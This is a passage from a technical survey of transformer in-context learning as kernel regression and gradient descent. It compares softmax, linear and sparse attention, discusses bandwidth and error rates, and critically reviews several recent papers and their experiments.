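The attention weights can be any function of the inner products between inputs. Softmax attention meets this condition, but Gaussian attention does so only if the inputs have equal norm. The proof reuses the rotation argument of Cheng and colleagues. The printed proof omits the previous estimate f_l from the update, but the argument still works with the term restored.

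The theorem is narrower than its informal version because the proof varies only the query–key matrices and treats all other weights as constants. The training loss could still fall if those other weights changed. From this theorem, Wang and colleagues suggest that a trained network with L layers will carry out L gradient steps, but training need not end at the stationary point the theorem describes. With softmax attention, even that stationary point does not give ordinary gradient steps, because of the division in softmax.

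### Synthetic classes and photographs

The experiments compare two versions of the model. One learns all its weights from a random start. In the other, the weights have the form the construction prescribes, and training sets little more than the embeddings, step size and bandwidth.

The main synthetic task had 25 classes with five-dimensional embeddings, and each prompt gave ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. Every prompt used a new latent function, a sum of five Gaussian bumps centred at random points. Each bump favoured one class. The bumps had different widths, so no single bandwidth could suit them all.

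With one layer and enough training prompts, the two versions reached nearly the same accuracy and loss, for both Gaussian and softmax attention. The two versions also agreed when each had two blocks, but the freely trained one needed more than 25,000 training prompts, while the constructed one needed fewer than 5,000. In the constructed version, a second block clearly improved accuracy. Further blocks, up to six, improved the probabilities more than the choice of class.

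Wang and colleagues examined the weights on a simpler task, with 20 classes, two-dimensional inputs and 100 examples. A different class was most likely in each quadrant of the plane, so the true function had sharp steps. After training, a single softmax layer compared tokens without using their labels, and its query–key product was close to a multiple of the identity. The product of its value and output matrices had the same form. These weights are good evidence that the layer performs one gradient-like step. The evidence for two blocks is weaker because Wang and colleagues compared only accuracy and loss.

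A test on photographs used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 900 for training and 100 for testing. Each prompt had ten images from each of five classes, plus a query image from one of the five. The inputs were 512 features per image from VGG, an older image-recognition network. The baseline was linear probing, which fits a new linear classifier to the 50 examples in each test prompt. One attention block was slightly less accurate than the probe, while two or three blocks matched it almost exactly without any change to their weights.

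The standard version of VGG was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If Wang and colleagues used that version, its features were learned partly from the test classes, even though the attention layers were not trained on them. Matching a linear classifier is also weak evidence about nonlinear kernels, since these features may already make the classes easy to separate with a linear rule.

### Stories from a single layer

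Wang and colleagues then applied the method to text, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They trained on simple children's stories and compared a one-layer version of the construction with a one-layer transformer. Both had eight heads and 512-dimensional embeddings.

Treating text as labelled examples requires choosing the inputs. Here the label y_i was the token at position i, and the input x_i was an embedding of the position alone. The query was the next position. The model therefore fits a function from positions to latent vectors and extends it by one position.

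This choice severely limits the model because attention depends only on position. For a given length of text, the attention weights are the same in every story. A head can give more weight to the last few tokens, but it cannot locate an earlier mention of a character's name. In the comparison transformer, the queries and keys depended on both the token and its position.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, graded 200 story endings for grammar, consistency, plot and creativity. The original endings scored well above those from either model. The transformer scored higher than the construction, but by a much smaller margin. Both models often got stuck repeating a sentence. When Wang and colleagues added a feed-forward layer after the attention output, the construction scored almost as well as the transformer.

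They emphasize that the construction has 8,000 attention parameters and the transformer 6 million. These counts exclude the token embeddings, which come to about 25.7 million numbers in each model, and the feed-forward layer. The models are therefore much closer in total size than in attention parameters.

The near-tie with the transformer suggests that one transformer layer can do about as well on simple stories without comparing the words at all, provided it includes a feed-forward layer. It does not show that the transformer performs gradient descent. The gradient step does not account for the feed-forward layer's contribution here, because that layer comes after the only update of f. *On the Role of MLP Layers in Transformer ICL with Categorical Outcomes* (Banerjee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies these layers.

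### One softmax layer as one gradient step

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, study how the division in softmax attention affects the gradient step in a single layer. They represent each label as a list y_i of C numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This is the model above with these lists as the class embeddings, so f(x) contains one score per class.

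Starting from f = 0, every class has probability 1/C. The error at example i is y_i minus a list in which every entry is 1/C, and one gradient step gives the scores

f(x) = δ Σ_i (y_i − 1/C) k(x, x_i)

The part with 1/C adds the same amount to every class's score. The softmax over classes ignores such a shift, so the prediction is

softmax(δ Σ_i k(x, x_i) y_i)

One layer whose attention function is k can compute the sum inside the brackets, and the output stage applies the softmax.

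Now let k be the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − x'|²/(2σ²)), and suppose that all inputs have length one. The length factors then cancel, so softmax attention with scores x·x_i/σ² uses the weights k(x, x_i) divided by their sum. If the value and output matrices multiply the labels by c, the layer's prediction is

softmax((c/d(x)) Σ_i k(x, x_i) y_i)

where d(x) is again the sum of the kernel weights at x. This is the kernel gradient step with step size

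δ(x) = c/d(x)

Dragutinović and colleagues call this a context-adaptive learning rate. The step is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. But as in Ren and Liu's result, each query needs its own step. The scores are c times a Nadaraya–Watson average of the labels, and "gradient descent with an adaptive step" is another description of that average.

The division strongly affects confidence. With five classes and c = 7.15, a class that receives all the attention weight has probability 0.997. If two classes share the weight equally, each has probability 0.48. These figures don't depend on how many examples lie nearby. But with a constant step size, ten close examples give a class ten times the score that one would, and a query far from all the examples gets nearly equal probabilities for every class.

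### Comparing a trained layer with the gradient step

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution. They drew five random points on the unit sphere as class prototypes and labeled each input with the class of its nearest prototype. The model never saw the prototypes. Each prompt contained 100 examples, 20 from each class, so predicting the most common label would not help. The main experiments used five-dimensional inputs.

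They then searched for the values of c and σ that gave the gradient step the lowest loss, and compared its predictions with those of the trained layer. They measured the distance between the two models' class probabilities. They also measured the distance and the cosine of the angle between the models' sensitivities, which are the derivatives of these probabilities with respect to the query. Comparing sensitivities is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, because two models can predict the same class even if their probabilities change differently when the query changes.

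The trained softmax layer agreed closely with the adaptive kernel step on all these measures. On individual prompts, the two also had almost the same loss, entropy and probability for the correct class. A trained linear layer agreed equally well with one step of ordinary gradient descent.

One can also read c and σ from the trained weights. With three-dimensional inputs, c was 7.15 and σ was about 0.30, on a sphere where points are at most 2 apart. The formula reproduced the layer's behaviour with these values, but not with moderately different ones. As the inputs went from two dimensions to ten, the learned bandwidth widened because fewer examples lay close to any query. In ten dimensions the agreement was slightly worse. The scale c was still growing when training ended, and the search had put its best value at about 8,000.

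All these models received new prototypes in every prompt. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used a limited number of prototype sets and added a feed-forward layer, so the model could memorize them. With two sets, it did so almost immediately. With 4, 8 or 16, it first learned to use the context, but its accuracy on new prototypes later declined. When that accuracy peaked, the model's weights resembled the gradient construction, but by the end of training they no longer did. With 512 or more sets, the model kept using the context for longer. So further training can remove the kernel step even from a model that has learned it.

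### Separating bandwidth from step size

Unlike linear attention, softmax attention has a bandwidth and a step size that varies with the query. Dragutinović and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by comparing four models at different context lengths.

| Model | Bandwidth | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | constant |
| Softmax attention with σ² = 1 | fixed | varies with the query |
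| Kernel gradient step | best value from a search | constant |
| Full softmax attention | learned | varies with the query |

Fixing σ² at 1 removed most of softmax's advantage. On the unit sphere, this bandwidth gives the nearest possible example only 7.4 times the weight of the farthest, so many distant examples can outweigh a few close ones. Linear attention has a similar problem with classes that occupy a small part of the sphere.

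The kernel step with the best bandwidth was about as accurate as full softmax attention, but its loss was higher. The match in accuracy follows from the formula, because at a given bandwidth, changing the step size multiplies all the class scores by the same positive number. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so the adaptive step can affect only the model's confidence.

Dividing by d(x) improved confidence here because of how the task distributes examples. Every class contributes 20 examples, however small its region, so the crowded parts of the sphere are where several small classes meet. Queries there are hard, and the division lowers their step size. When Dragutinović and colleagues placed queries in the most and least crowded parts of two-dimensional contexts, the best constant step size differed between the two groups, and the adaptive step came close to both values. In a task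 where crowding means many examples of one class, a crowded region would justify more confidence, and the same division would discard that evidence.

### Ruling out distant labels

Some of the trained softmax layers attended to the most distant examples and subtracted those labels from the scores, instead of attending to nearby examples and copying their labels. Dragutinović and colleagues call the first strategy elimination and the second selection. Across 20 random starts per setting, most runs learned selection in the default settings. Elimination was more common when there were few classes, and with only two, ruling one out is the same as choosing the other.

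In the formula, elimination makes both the factor 1/σ² in the attention scores and the output scale c negative. The similarity becomes exp(−βx·x_i), with β positive, which is largest when x_i lies opposite the query. Like the earlier example exp(−xx'), this similarity is not a kernel, so elimination is not a gradient step in an RKHS, although it still fits the general form of a weighted sum of labels.

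A short calculation suggests why training can go either way. The initial weights were very small, so the scores βx·x_i were close to zero, and the attention weight on example i was approximately

(1 + β(x·x_i − m))/n

where m is the average of x·x_i over the context. After multiplication by c, the constant part adds the same amount to every class, since the classes are equally common. What distinguishes the classes depends only on the product cβ, which stays the same if both signs change. Near the start of training, selection and elimination thus make almost the same predictions, and both resemble linear attention. They separate only as the weights grow, and this calculation does not explain why selection wins more often.

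## How accurate can such predictions be, and what sets the bandwidth?

In the classification experiments above, the learned bandwidth increased with the input dimension. A standard calculation in statistics gives a similar pattern. A softmax head with Gaussian weights averages the labels of examples near the query. A bandwidth that is too wide blurs the function, and one that is too narrow includes too few labels to average out the noise.

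### Blur and noise

Suppose that each label is f(x_i) plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², and that the n inputs are spread evenly over a region with d dimensions. Suppose also that

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ B|x − x'|^α

for some α between 0 and 1. A larger α means a smoother function. With α = 1, f has a maximum slope of B. To keep the algebra short, replace the Gaussian weights with equal weights on all examples within a distance h of the query, and zero weight elsewhere.

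Even without noise, the average can differ from f(x), because it includes values of f up to a distance h away. This error is the bias, and it is at most Bh^α. The noise adds variance. The volume of the window is proportional to h^d, so it contains about nh^d examples, and averaging them reduces the noise variance to σ²/(nh^d). Up to constant factors, the expected squared error is at most

B²h^(2α) + σ²/(nh^d)

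The sum is close to its minimum when the two terms are equal, which gives

h = (σ²/(nB²))^(1/(2α+d))

and a squared error proportional to n^(−2α/(2α+d)). No other method has a faster worst-case rate over this class of functions, so the rate is a property of the problem and not a weakness of attention.

With α = 1, the error is proportional to n^(−2/3) in one dimension and to n^(−1/6) in ten. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 32 times as many examples in one dimension, but a million times as many in ten dimensions.

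### The width that minimizes the training loss

A single head cannot evaluate this formula for each prompt, because the scale of W_Q and W_K is fixed after training. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar et al., 2024) studies which scale gives the lowest average error over the training tasks for one softmax head that uses the labels as its values. In the simplest case, the inputs lie on the unit sphere and the scores are w x·x_i. The length factors then cancel, so the weights are Gaussian with bandwidth 1/√w. Increasing w therefore narrows the window, unlike in the earlier case of Gaussian inputs and an unlimited context.

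Their tasks are random functions with slopes of at most B. For one family, in which two slopes meet at a kink, they prove that over a wide range of noise levels the best w lies between constant multiples of

Λ^(1/(d+2)) and Λ^(2/(d+2)), where Λ = nB²/σ²

The calculation above gives w = 1/h² = Λ^(2/(d+2)) for α = 1, which is the upper end of this range. The window narrows when the tasks are steeper, the labels less noisy or the contexts longer. The best head weights all examples equally if every training function is constant, and attends only to the nearest example if the functions change so fast that no other example is informative.

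In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, the norm of the combined query–key matrix grew with B and n, and grew more slowly when the labels were noisier. Collins and colleagues then found that the steepness of the training functions mattered more than their shape. They trained heads on affine functions (linear functions plus a constant), kinked functions and cosines, all with a maximum slope of 1, and each head did about equally well on all three families. But when they tested on cosines with a maximum slope of 1, heads trained on cosines with a maximum slope of 0.1 or 10 did much worse than the head trained on affine functions.

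They conclude that matching steepness is both sufficient and necessary, but their theorem supports necessity only for large mismatches. For steeper test tasks, the theorem's lower bound on the error exceeds its upper bound for matching tasks only if the slopes differ by more than a factor of about Λ^(1/(2(d+2))).

Training often has to change the scale a lot. Santos and colleagues point out that the usual division by √m corresponds to a bandwidth of m^(1/4) when queries and keys have length one. For m = 64, the bandwidth is 2.83, which is more than the unit sphere's diameter of 2, so the nearest possible example gets only 1.28 times the weight of the farthest.

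### The objection to functional gradient descent

Collins and colleagues present the learned window as a simpler explanation than functional gradient descent. They object that the construction by Cheng and colleagues guarantees good predictions only if the attention function is the kernel that generated the labels, and that softmax is not a kernel. They add that, on that account, the model learns only the distribution of the inputs during pretraining, and its knowledge about the labels comes from the choice of attention function.

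The first objection is correct about the optimality theorem, although a stack of softmax layers can still fit every label in the context, as derived above. The second identifies a real gap, because the theorem of Cheng and colleagues does not determine the free number that sets the bandwidth in the stationary points they found. Collins and colleagues determine how that number should scale for one layer, so their result adds to the earlier account more than it refutes it.

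A window based only on steepness and noise is also an inefficient way to learn a simple family of functions. An affine function of five inputs has six unknown coefficients, so without noise, least squares recovers it exactly from six examples in general position. A head that averages nearby labels still has some bias after 200 examples. It treats an affine function like any other function with the same slope, which explains why it transfers so well but needs so many examples.

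Larger networks can adapt to the smoothness of the function in each prompt. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) studies pretraining on a mixture of smooth and rough functions. The best predictor for such a mixture is the posterior mean, which uses the examples in the prompt to infer how smooth the current function is. The paper proves that a large enough softmax transformer, given enough pretraining data, approximates this predictor and reaches the optimal rate for each level of smoothness. A shift in the mix of tasks between training and testing magnifies only the approximation error, which more pretraining can make as small as desired. The proof relies on transformers being able to approximate general functions, so it doesn't show whether a trained network adapts by changing a bandwidth or in some other way.

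One could also adjust the temperature after training. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) studies this for an approximation of softmax whose weights imitate ridge regression.

### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

The slow rate in ten dimensions assumes that the inputs fill all ten. If they lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside a D-dimensional space, a window of small width h contains about nh^d of the n examples, however large D is. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove error bounds for transformers.

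They first construct a five-layer transformer that computes the Gaussian-weighted average exactly. The prompt gets n extra tokens, one per example. The first four layers use ReLU attention to write −|x − x_i|²/h² and a copy of y_i into each extra token. In the last layer, the query attends to these tokens with softmax, using the first quantity as the score and the copied label as the value. Because the network computes the distances explicitly, inputs with large norms get no extra weight, and the inputs do not have to lie on a sphere. The same weights work for every function, but they depend on n and h. Each layer may need up to nD heads, so a longer prompt needs a wider network.

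For a transformer of this size that minimizes the loss on Γ training tasks, they bound the squared error. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

nD³/√Γ + n^(−2α/(2α+d))

The first term is the error due to learning the procedure from a limited number of tasks, and the second is the error of the kernel average itself. The exponent depends on the dimension of the surface, not on D. But with α = 1 and d = 2, Γ has to grow like n³D⁶ before the second term dominates.

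Shen and colleagues describe their rate as optimal up to logarithmic factors, but the lower bound they cite is for noisy labels, and their labels have no noise. Without noise, copying the label of the nearest example gives a squared error of order n^(−2α/d). On a two-dimensional surface with α = 1, this error is of order 1/n, while their rate gives 1/√n. Their result is still a valid upper bound, but it isn't the best possible for their problem.

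They also tested whether trained attention resembles a Gaussian kernel. They trained on 50,000 functions on an ordinary sphere, each a random combination of ten fixed wave patterns. They then compared the last layer's attention scores with exp(−|x − x_i|²) on 5,000 new prompts.

| Examples in the context | Average correlation | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
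| 16 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The highest correlation is the least informative, because it comes from only four points, which often line up by chance. Almost any weight that falls with distance would correlate with a Gaussian, and they compared the scores with a Gaussian of only one bandwidth. So the experiment is decent evidence that the last layer favours nearby examples, but weak evidence for a particular kernel. They also sorted the attention scores of one head in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, from highest to lowest and saw a kernel-like curve. Any list of scores declines once sorted, so this curve is no evidence about distance.

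### Bias at the edge of the data

In the small example, the Gaussian average is exact at query 1 but too low at query 2, where all the other examples lie on one side.

The same happens for smooth functions in general. The slope's effects on opposite sides of an interior query cancel, leaving a bias of order h². Near the edge they do not cancel, and the bias is of order h. The affected strip is about h wide, so it adds about h² × h = h³ to the average squared error, while the interior adds about h⁴. Balancing h³ against the variance 1/(nh^d) gives an error of order n^(−3/(d+3)). Without the edge, it would be n^(−4/(d+4)). Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, prove that a kernel average cannot beat the n^(−3/(d+3)) rate if the function is steep enough at the edge.

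In high dimensions, most points in a cube are near its boundary. If its sides have length 1, the share of its volume within 0.05 of the boundary is 10% in one dimension and 65% in ten.

The standard remedy is to fit a line near the query instead of a constant. Let w_i be the kernel weight of example i. Local linear regression chooses b and a to minimize

Σ_i w_i (y_i − b − a·(x_i − x))²

and predicts b. The solution is still a weighted sum of labels. With z_i = x_i − x, the weight on example i is

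w_i (1 − z_i·ρ) / Σ_j w_j (1 − z_j·ρ), where ρ = (Σ_j w_j z_j z_jᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_j w_j z_j

The vector ρ measures how unevenly the examples are spread around the query. If they balance, ρ is zero and the formula gives the ordinary average. At query 3 in the small example, the weights are −0.15, −0.70 and 1.85, and the prediction is 3, compared with 1.79 for the Gaussian average. The negative weights allow predictions outside the range of the labels. Local linear regression reproduces any straight line exactly, and Zuo and colleagues prove that it reaches the faster rate n^(−4/(d+4)) even when the data have an edge.

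Zuo and colleagues built local linear attention into a layer and tested it on sequences of 1,024 pairs in which the linear rule and the region of the inputs changed at regular intervals. Within each segment, local linear attention kept improving as examples arrived, while softmax attention did not. A layer that fits one linear function to the whole sequence did better than local linear attention only before the first change. The task suits local linear attention particularly well because the true function is linear within every segment. On a task that requires tracking a series of swaps, it was no better than softmax attention. It also needs much more computation, because it has to solve a system of linear equations for every query, and Zuo and colleagues did not test it on large language models.

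Higher-degree polynomials can exploit a function's derivatives beyond the second, which an average with Gaussian weights cannot. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)) to every α > 0. In ten dimensions, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 3,200 times as many examples with α = 2, compared with a million times as many with α = 1.

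Their transformer first computes each input's position relative to the query, the kernel weights, and products of the coordinates. It then solves the weighted least-squares problem by gradient descent, much as the layer-by-layer construction does. About log n steps are enough, because with high probability the eigenvalues of this problem stay within fixed bounds. The number of parameters also grows like log n. With α = 1 and d = 2, the required number of training sequences grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors, even if the labels are noisy. Because d counts all the input coordinates, the result does not improve when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface.

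Ching and colleagues also trained a 12-block transformer on random functions of three inputs and compared it with a local cubic fit, given 15 to 35 examples. The transformer was more accurate. But a cubic in three dimensions has 20 coefficients, which is a lot for so few examples, and only the transformer had been trained on functions of the same family.

### Windows with a sharp boundary

The sparse alternatives to softmax mentioned above give distant examples a weight of exactly zero, however long the context is. In sparsemax, for instance, the weight on example i is

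max(0, x·x_i/γ − τ)

where γ is the temperature and τ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. For vectors of length one, x·x_i = 1 − |x − x_i|²/2. Santos and colleagues use this to show that the weight is proportional to the Epanechnikov kernel, with a bandwidth h that satisfies

h² = 2 − 2γτ

The bandwidth now depends on the context. If k examples coincide with the query and all the others are far away, each of the k gets weight 1/k, and h² = 2γ/k. The window is therefore narrower where examples are denser. Since τ depends only on the queries and keys, the window cannot adjust directly to label noise or to how steeply the labels change.

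Entmax, a related family of attention functions, raises the Epanechnikov formula to a power r and approaches the Gaussian as r grows. Averaging the k highest-scoring examples with equal weights is k-nearest-neighbour regression.

Santos and colleagues compared these kernels in Memory Mosaics on a benchmark of artificial languages. With 1,000 training examples, last-token accuracy was 94.2% for sparsemax and 93.9% for the Gaussian kernel. With 40,000, it was 95.4% for both. Equal weights on the 16 nearest neighbours reached only 86.4%. On children's stories, the adaptive kernels had a lower loss in models with one or eight layers, but the difference almost disappeared with 12 layers.

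The advantage was clearer on a recall task with sequences much longer than those in training. At 16 times the training length, accuracy was 89% with entmax (r = 3) and 68% with a Gaussian kernel restricted to the 32 nearest neighbours. At 64 times the training length, accuracy fell to 25% and 5%, respectively. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

The narrowest window contains only the nearest example. For inputs on a sphere, softmax attention approaches this nearest-neighbor rule as the scale of the scores goes to infinity. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, prove that gradient descent can learn this rule. In the simplest version of their task, each example has a random label of 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the label of the example nearest to the query. The training loss of one softmax layer converges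 to zero, even though the loss is not convex. The proof requires frozen values and a starting point that discourages the query from attending to itself.

The trained layer also follows the nearest-neighbour rule on new distributions over the sphere, provided examples with other labels are usually farther from the query by a clear margin. A bandwidth of zero is best for this training task. But on noisy regression tasks, copying one label also copies its noise, so the squared error stays at or above σ² however many examples there are.

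### Softmax against other weights

Linear attention has no bandwidth, since multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the relative weights unchanged. Collins and colleagues prove that on their kinked functions its error stays above a constant multiple of B², no matter how long the context is. One linear head predicts a linear function of the query, so its predictions at x and −x have opposite signs. But the tasks include a random constant between −B and B, which has the same value at x and −x. The head can't fit this constant, which adds an average squared error of B²/3. An extra input coordinate equal to 1 would let the head fit the constant, but the head would still miss the symmetric part of the kink.

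Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, compare several kinds of weights on a retrieval task. Each sequence contains n tokens, and the answer is a linear function v·x_i of just one of them, at a random position. A hidden direction k, the same in every sequence, indicates which token is relevant. In the cases they study, the probability that token i is the relevant one is

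exp(c k·x_i) / Σ_j exp(c k·x_j)

for some constant c. The best prediction averages the possible answers v·x_i using these probabilities, and that is exactly what a softmax head computes once it has learned k and v.

In one version, the relevant token is always the one with the largest value of k·x_i. Always answering zero gives an error of 1. Softmax attention can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero by sharpening its scores. For linear attention, the formula of Duranthon and colleagues gives an error of 0.43 with three tokens and 0.93 with 100. These values are minimums over a restricted set of weights, and their simulations indicate that training stays close to that set.

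Part of softmax attention's advantage over linear attention comes from dividing by the sum of the weights. Suppose k gives no information about the position, and sequences have one, two or three tokens with equal probability. The best softmax head averages the tokens and has an error of 0.39. Linear attention has to use the same multiplier for every length, and its error is 0.50.

The exponential in softmax also contributes to its accuracy. Duranthon and colleagues tested a normalized softplus, which grows only linearly for large scores, and an unnormalized S-shaped function. Both had errors between those of linear attention and softmax. Varying the sequence length made the S-shaped function less accurate but did not affect the softplus in this way. In longer sequences, the softplus fell further behind softmax because its weight on the relevant token did not grow fast enough to outweigh all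 the others.

With limited training data, softmax also had a lower error than linear attention in every reported comparison, although it was no longer optimal. However, the task favours softmax, because the probability of relevance is a softmax of the scores.

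## What if the task needs a learned measure of similarity?

When most of the input coordinates have no effect on the label, the distance between two inputs is a poor guide to whether their labels are alike. Suppose each input has 100 coordinates, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the label is g(a·x), where a is a unit vector and g is some function. The squared distance between two inputs is 200 on average, and only 2 of that comes from the difference along a. The rest is unrelated to the label and varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 28. An example that matches the query exactly along a can therefore easily be farther from the query than one that does not.

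By the earlier bandwidth calculation, an average based on the full distance has an error proportional to n^(−1/51) when g has a bounded slope. Cutting that error to a tenth takes 10⁵¹ times as many examples. If attention compared only a·x with a·x_i, the task would be one-dimensional, and the same reduction would take 32 times as many examples.

How a transformer can get a better measure of similarity depends on what the tasks share. If *a* is the same in every task, training can store it in W_Q and W_K. If the tasks share a set of nonlinear features, earlier layers can compute those features for attention to compare. But if *a* changes from prompt to prompt, training can't store it in the weights, so the network has to infer it from the labelled examples.

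### Directions that all tasks share

Shen and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on adaptive kernel learners, assume that each label is g(Uᵀx) plus noise. The matrix U reduces D coordinates to r and is the same in every task, but g is new each time. The natural weights are

exp(−|Uᵀ(x − x_i)|²/h²)

divided by their sum. Shen and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that computes this average exactly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they bound the error after training on Γ tasks by

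n^(−2α/(2α+r)) + nD²/√Γ

where α again measures the smoothness of g. The exponent now contains r instead of D, even if the inputs fill all D dimensions. Training bears the cost of finding U. With α = 1 and r = 1, Γ has to grow like n^(10/3)D⁴ before the second term is as small as the first.

They also trained transformers on prompts with 16 examples each, where the inputs had five coordinates and the labels depended on two fixed directions. They then measured how well the last layer's attention scores correlated with several sets of weights.

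| Weights | Correlation, linear tasks | Correlation, nonlinear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, two relevant directions | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian, all five coordinates | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Least squares, two relevant directions | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Least squares, all five coordinates | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The weights restricted to the relevant directions fit better in every comparison, which is good evidence that training found those directions. The evidence about the kernel's shape is weaker. On linear tasks, the Gaussian and least-squares weights fit almost equally well, although they describe quite different procedures. The trained networks also had one head per layer, while the construction for nonlinear tasks may need n heads, so the networks probably produced their weights in a different way. Shen and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds the construction.

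### Features from a deep network

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, put a deep feedforward network φ in front of one linear attention layer. The network turns each input into N features, and the prediction is

(1/n) Σ_i y_i φ(x_i)ᵀMφ(x)

The matrix M is constrained to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so the similarity φ(x_i)ᵀMφ(x) is a kernel in the strict sense, though one learned in training.

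For functions of d inputs with smoothness α, they bound the error of the model that minimizes the training loss by three terms, up to constants and logarithms:

N^(−2α/d) + N/n + N²/Γ

The first term is the error from using only N features, the second is from estimating N coefficients from n examples, and the third is from learning the N² entries of M from Γ tasks. With N close to n^(d/(2α+d)) and enough tasks, the total error shrinks at the rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)), the best possible worst-case rate. For α = 1 and d = 2, this takes about √n features and n^1.5 tasks. The local polynomial construction by Ching and colleagues needs far fewer training sequences because it does not have to store a large set of features.

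Stored features help most when the tasks share an unusual set of them. Suppose every task combines the same basis functions, which are rougher than the B-splines (smooth piecewise polynomials) of the standard setting, with smoothness τ < α. A method without access to the basis can do no better than n^(−2τ/(2τ+d)) in the worst case. Kim and colleagues show that enough pretraining restores the faster rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)). With d = 1, τ = 1 and α = 2, the error improves from n^(−2/3) to n^(−4/5). Their upper bound guarantees this improvement with about n^1.6 tasks, while their lower bound rules it out only with fewer than about n^0.2, so it is still unclear how many tasks pretraining needs.

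Kim and colleagues also point out that when a function is rough in a few places and smooth elsewhere, the best method puts its detail where the function is rough, and features fixed in advance cannot do that. This limitation holds for their model, in which attention comes last. In a deeper transformer, however, an earlier attention layer can compute features that depend on the prompt, so Kim and colleagues go too far when they conclude that in-context learning in general has this weakness because the weights do not change at inference.

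### Attention that builds the features itself

A deep ReLU network can only approximate the product of two numbers, and it needs more layers to be more accurate. Attention already multiplies queries by keys, and *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this multiplication to build polynomial features exactly.

Each token starts with a single number x_i and some empty slots. Positional encodings let a ReLU attention head select one pair of tokens, multiply two chosen entries and write the product into an empty slot. Later layers multiply existing powers together, so the number of layers grows only like log p for polynomials of degree p. Afterwards, every token, including the query, holds the list v(x) = (1, x, x², ..., x^p).

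A final linear attention layer then fits the polynomial. It predicts

(1/n) Σ_i y_i v(x_i)ᵀΣ⁻¹v(x)

where Σ is the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the input distribution. For straight lines and inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], the similarity v(x_i)ᵀΣ⁻¹v(x) is simply 1 + 3x_i x. This is the earlier shortcut of storing an average inverse in the weights, so the fit is not exact. Given the points (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), least squares recovers the line y = x, but the attention layer predicts 0.75x, because these two inputs are less spread out than usual.

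The same shortcut appears in the error bound, which for fixed p and exact polynomials is of order

1/n + √(n/Γ)

up to logarithms. The labels have no noise, so least squares would have zero error once n exceeds p. If the true functions are only close to polynomials, the bound gains a term that no amount of data removes. The factor √n in the second term arises because the construction uses a number of heads proportional to n. Γ therefore has to grow like n³ for the two terms to balance. For piecewise linear splines, Hsu and colleagues need only two attention layers and no feedforward layers.

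In experiments on polynomials of degree 4, the error followed a similar trend whether the number of heads stayed at four or grew, so the growing number is probably needed only for the proof. The error fell as 1/Γ, faster than the bound predicts. A network with only softmax attention was about as accurate as one with the architecture from the theory, while a purely linear network improved more slowly as the data increased. There is no obvious reason for a softmax network to build the list of powers, so the similar accuracy is not evidence that either network built it.

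### Feature maps that make attention cheaper

Explicit features can also reduce computation. If the similarity is φ(x)·φ(x_i), a layer can compute Σ_i y_i φ(x_i) once and reuse it for every query, so the computation grows linearly with the length of the prompt. Softmax attention has to compare every pair of tokens. Choosing φ is difficult. *LUNA* (2025) learns it during training and applies the same map to queries and keys, which guarantees a valid kernel.

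Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, study how many features such a map needs. Their target similarity is a Gaussian kernel with a separate scale for each coordinate,

exp(−Σ_l λ_l²(x_l − x'_l)²)

where the sorted scales λ_l shrink at least as fast as l^(−θ). Most coordinates then hardly matter, and a small neural network can supply the few features that do. They bound the squared error after training on Γ contexts by Γ to the power

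−ξ/(2ξ + γ/(γ−1))

times logarithms. Here ξ can be any number below θ, and γ > 1 limits how far the input distributions may stray from a Gaussian. With γ = 2, the exponent is −0.25 for ξ = 1 and −0.45 for ξ = 10. It does not contain the input dimension, although the constant in front does. The result also requires Γ³ tokens in each context.

Liu and Zhou report that the products of query and key matrices in pretrained language models do have rapidly shrinking eigenvalues, so attention in these models also depends mainly on a few directions. However, the contexts in their theorem contain inputs without labels, and the network's response to a query has to be based on the distribution of those inputs. Their results on feature maps also apply to regression from labelled examples, but their error rate doesn't.

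### What linear attention extracts from a nonlinear task

Now let the direction a change with every prompt. One linear attention head can still find it, at least approximately. The head computes the average of y_i x_i over the context and takes its inner product with the query. Split each Gaussian input into its part along a and the part at right angles to a. The second part is independent of the label, so its contribution averages to zero. With many examples, the average tends to

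c_1 a, where c_1 = E[z g(z)]

and z is a standard Gaussian number. The head thus predicts a multiple of a·x, the one projection that matters.

But it loses the shape of g. To measure this loss, we can write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and so on), which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution and each have an average square of one. If c_k is the coefficient of the degree-k polynomial, the head can use only the term c_1 z.

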